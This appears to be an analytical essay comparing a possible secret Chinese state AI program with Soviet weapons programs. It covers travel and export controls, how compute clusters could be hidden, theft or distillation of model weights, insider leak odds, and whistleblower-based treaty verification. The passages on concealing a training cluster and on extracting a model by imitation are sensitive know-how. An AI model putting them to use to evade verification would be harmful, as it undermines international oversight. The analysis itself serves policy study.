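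The government seems more worried about losing technology and talent to foreign companies than about spies. Its concern grew after Meta bought Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of the firm's founders from leaving China while it investigated. But the travel rules deprive foreign intelligence services of many chances to meet Chinese sources abroad. The requirement for relatives resembles the Soviet practice of using families as hostages, since an engineer who wanted to defect would have to get his family out too.

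These controls are still milder than the Soviet ones. But China has for years applied similar restrictions to nuclear scientists, so the staff of a secret state program would presumably face at least as much control. The restrictions could backfire. Bloomberg reports that they may push ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers, and people who feel trapped may become resentful, as Penkovsky did when his career stalled.

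On 16 October 2026 the government also published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including chip designs and the weights and source code of advanced models. According to the Russian news site CNews (2026), the draft sets thresholds of 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), or a place among the world's ten best models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source technology would be exempt. The draft would therefore give Beijing more say over how companies transfer their models, but it would not make published models secret. The government could adopt the draft by the end of 2026.

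### Hiding that a program exists

Training a large model takes many specialized chips and a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts. Only about 500 data centers in the world drew more than 10 megawatts, so a new 130-megawatt one should attract attention. But military ship reactors can produce that much power, so a state could avoid using the public grid. It could also put the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity.

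*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates how large a hidden cluster could be from the number of chips produced. Of 20.2 million chips, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Many of the other 4.5 million are probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. The paper treats this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If the missing chips were H100s, running them together would take about 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear power station, so power use probably restricts a hidden cluster to a smaller size than the chip count does. The paper concludes that hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence.

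Satellite and infrared photographs, suppliers' records and news reports could help to find a secret data center, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), but a carefully hidden one would be hard to find this way. Hiding one underwater seems impractical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that large training runs need too much hands-on maintenance. Only a few companies make suitable pressure vessels, and outsiders can track the ships that lay power cables.

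The Soviet atomic program is the best guide here. Western intelligence learned of it within about a year, partly because a source at an East German plant reported shipments of unusually pure calcium. The Gladstone report suggests watching the suppliers of AI projects similarly. It predicts, in a passage quoted by TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that mysteriously slow deliveries of Chinese generators and transformers will mean China is diverting them to its own project. But ordinary shortages can also delay transformers, and thousands of companies buy AI chips and electrical equipment for routine business. The calcium was more informative because hardly anyone except a bomb program needed so much of it.

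Small-scale research is far easier to hide than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half the new methods in two leading models. No known technique could reliably find every cluster of that size. But some methods that work in small tests fail in large models, so a serious program would eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster.

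### Hiding what a model can do

Outsiders who know about a data center still have to work out how good its models are. Arnold argues that they would rely too heavily on counting chips, computing power and data centers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to build than leading American models. Its developers attributed this partly to better algorithms. American officials and AI developers said they were surprised, although DeepSeek was a private company with no obvious need to hide.

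American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb went wrong in much the same way. Analysts estimated Soviet progress from uranium supplies and missed the date by nearly four years. In both cases, they could measure one input but knew too little about the others. The relation between inputs and results is even less certain in AI. Scher notes that nobody can yet reliably predict how a change in computing power, data or methods will affect what a model can do.

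The comparison with the Soviet bomb program fails at the final stage, because a finished AI model is easier to hide. A bomb has to be tested by exploding it, and American aircraft collected debris from the first Soviet test within days in 1949. A government can test an AI model inside the building where it was trained and keep using it there. Outsiders might notice the results, such as a sudden improvement in Chinese cyberattacks, but these could have other causes. If the government released the model, foreign engineers could study it much as American specialists studied Belenko's MiG-25, but the government might keep a better model for itself.

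Arnold also expects China to spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is, since a state that seemed close to superintelligence would invite sabotage. Khrushchev did the opposite when he let Americans believe that he had more missiles than he did. American analysts corrected that error by photographing launch sites. They would find it much harder to expose China if it pretended that its AI program was behind, because computers running an excellent model look the same as computers running a poor one.

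How soon outsiders learn of a program may matter even more than how secret it is. British intelligence learned of the KGB's Operation RYaN about two years after it began, which was quick for a Soviet secret program. Aschenbrenner expects the outcome of an AI race to depend on whether the leader is ahead by one or two years or by only one or two months. If he is right, a two-year delay in learning of a Chinese program could be longer than the whole race.

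### Methods and weights

Much of the knowledge needed to build a leading model consists of methods that a few people could explain from memory. Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He thinks AI labs could keep their secrets because trading firms do, even though an hour's conversation with a competitor could give away a trading firm's whole advantage.

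Klaus Fuchs is the closest historical parallel because he understood the bomb's design and could explain it as well as hand over papers. The Soviet Union still needed several years to build reactors and produce plutonium, but a rival AI lab that already had enough chips might use a stolen training method within weeks. AI methods also change quickly, so a defector's knowledge would probably go out of date much faster than Fuchs's did. A foreign intelligence service would need an agent in place to follow a program over time.

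Weights are easier to copy than methods because they are a file. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes copying them as trivial for anyone with unrestricted access, even though they can take up several terabytes. The theft of the Xinjiang Police Files is a better guide to this danger than any Soviet case, because a hacker copied thousands of files remotely. But those files were on county police computers, whereas a state AI program could keep its weights on machines with no outside connection, limit how much data anyone could move, and require two people to approve each sensitive action, as the US National Security Agency did after Edward Snowden's leaks.

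A hacker would then need help from someone inside. But a thief might not have to copy the file. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research organization RAND, said there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be certain that nobody could extract secrets from it. A rival can, for example, train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek did this with an OpenAI model. A program that let only a few trusted officials use its model would largely avoid this risk but would get less use out of the model.

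### How likely insiders are to talk

Small teams are a good reason to expect fewer leaks. In a simplified form of Grimes's formula, where *p* is each insider's yearly chance of approaching a foreign service, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so within *t* years is

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

Suppose *p*, the chance that a given member of a program volunteers to a foreign service in a given year, is one in 10,000. This figure is invented. A team of 200 would then have about a 10 percent chance of producing a volunteer in five years, and a program of 5,000 would have about a 92 percent chance. Nobody knows the real value of *p* for Chinese AI researchers, and survivorship bias makes it hard to estimate from known cases. The calculation also leaves out whether the foreign service would believe the volunteer.

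A leading AI program would probably need far more than 200 people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions researchers, data center operators, cooling technicians and equipment sellers. Most support staff would know that a large data center existed, but few would know what its models could do. Compartmentation would therefore hide the program's methods and capabilities better than its existence.

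The number of people with dangerous knowledge may also shrink. Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, perhaps eventually all of it. A program that relied on these systems would need fewer people, so it would have fewer potential defectors than any Soviet weapons program did.

China's digital surveillance is another reason to think a Chinese state AI program would be harder to penetrate. A Soviet library card recorded who had borrowed a document, but a modern computer system can also record who opened, copied or sent a file. Such records might have exposed Tolkachev, though probably not Mitrokhin. The records help only if someone reads them before the employee has finished taking secrets.

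Between 2010 and 2012, China destroyed the CIA's network there. This is the best direct evidence that Chinese counterintelligence is formidable, though the CIA's own mistakes contributed to the losses. The losses may have discouraged later volunteers, who would have good reason to doubt the CIA could protect them.

Other evidence suggests that some insiders would still talk. Soviet citizens volunteered to spy on their government despite the threat of execution and travel rules harsher than China's, and Chinese courts have recently convicted employees of research institutes for selling secrets. Purges such as the one that removed Zhang Youxia can frighten officials into silence, but they also give those who expect arrest a reason to leave.

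A state AI program might also depend on private companies for chips, networks or engineers. China's security services used contractors such as i-Soon, whose files became public. The controls used in weapons programs would be harder to enforce on a supplier with commercial customers, although a careful government could tell it very little. Foreign services could try to hack the supplier without recruiting anyone, which they could not do against Soviet programs.

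Chinese researchers learn from open papers and publish many of their own, so foreign experts can follow the general direction of their work. Two leaders of the Wuhan institutes had been professors at American universities, and their ideas are well known abroad. But a secret program could use published research without publishing its own, so reliance on published work affects the claim less than it may seem. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading American labs had already stopped publishing their advances.

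Arnold is probably right that insiders would be harder to recruit in a Chinese state program than in American labs, at least while American companies remain poorly protected. The case is weaker for remote intrusion, since both countries depend on complicated computer systems that can have hidden flaws. It is weakest for a comparison with an equally secret American program, which evidence about private labs can't support. Stricter controls would also slow a program's work, as they did in Soviet science. Most of the specialists Harris and Harris consulted doubted that a government could manage such fast-moving research day to day.

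### What treaty researchers expect from whistleblowers

Researchers who study AI treaties expect a lot from human sources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the use of spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible and estimates that governments could have them ready in under a year. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends rewards for people who reveal hidden data centers, to supplement technical detection.

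Scher compares 28 ways of checking whether a country is secretly continuing banned AI research, and concludes that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective. He suggests anonymous reporting channels and large payments, modelled on an American program that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected. That program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which China's new approval rule for relatives would make harder in the cases where it mattered most.

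These judgments are informed but untested. Scher describes his ranking as informal and is unsure how well countries could verify such limits. He thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs were, because chips and data centers are the only inputs that take up much physical space. His paper builds on a draft agreement he helped write, so similar conclusions in other papers from the same circle should not count as independent confirmation.

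The papers also assume that an international agreement exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments would sign one only if many people feared advanced AI, and that some of those people would then report violations. Without an agreement, a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a state program would be betraying his country's secrets, and no international body would protect him.

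The Soviet biological program broke a treaty for years before a senior insider defected, which suggests that an agreement may not be enough. A government that broke an AI agreement could tell its staff, as Soviet officials did, that the other side was cheating too. Unlike the 1972 treaty, the proposed AI agreements would include inspections and safe ways to report violations. These measures might persuade more people to come forward, but nobody has tried them with a secret program in China.

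### Stealing the technology and knowing what it can do

Aschenbrenner mainly fears that China will steal American models and methods, while Arnold worries that the United States will not know how far China has got. Stealing a model requires the complete weights, and stealing a method requires enough detail to use it. Tracking a program may require only a few reliable facts, such as how well its newest model performs, but those facts need updating every few months. China's success at stealing from American companies therefore does not show that American intelligence is unable to follow Chinese progress.

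American companies can download the weights of published Chinese models without stealing anything, but they cannot learn from the files what the same developer is testing internally. An agent who reported the results of secret tests would tell the United States a great deal, even without bringing out any technology. Stealing the weights of an unpublished model would provide both the technology and knowledge of its abilities, since American engineers could run the model and measure them. They would still not learn what China's leaders planned to do with it. A foreign intelligence service would need a source close to the leadership to learn that, and Gordievsky's reports on Soviet fears show how hard such information is to interpret.

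Hannas and colleagues conclude that American and allied governments have no reliable way to follow Chinese AI progress. They cite an earlier CSET paper that two of them wrote, and they do not test how well American agencies perform, but the surprise over DeepSeek fits their conclusion. Hannas was formerly the CIA's senior expert on open sources about China, and most of what he and his colleagues found in Wuhan came from public websites and newspapers. Some American ignorance therefore seems to come from not looking, as happened when Western governments closed their biological weapons desks after 1969. More analysts who read Chinese could reduce that ignorance, even without new spies.

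Spying to monitor a program can look like theft to the country being watched. Arnold notes that the same access would serve either purpose, and a security team that found an intruder in its computers might also suspect sabotage. During the Cold War, the superpowers reduced this danger by agreeing not to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of checking compliance with arms treaties. The United States and China have no such agreement for AI, and satellites could not measure a model's abilities anyway.
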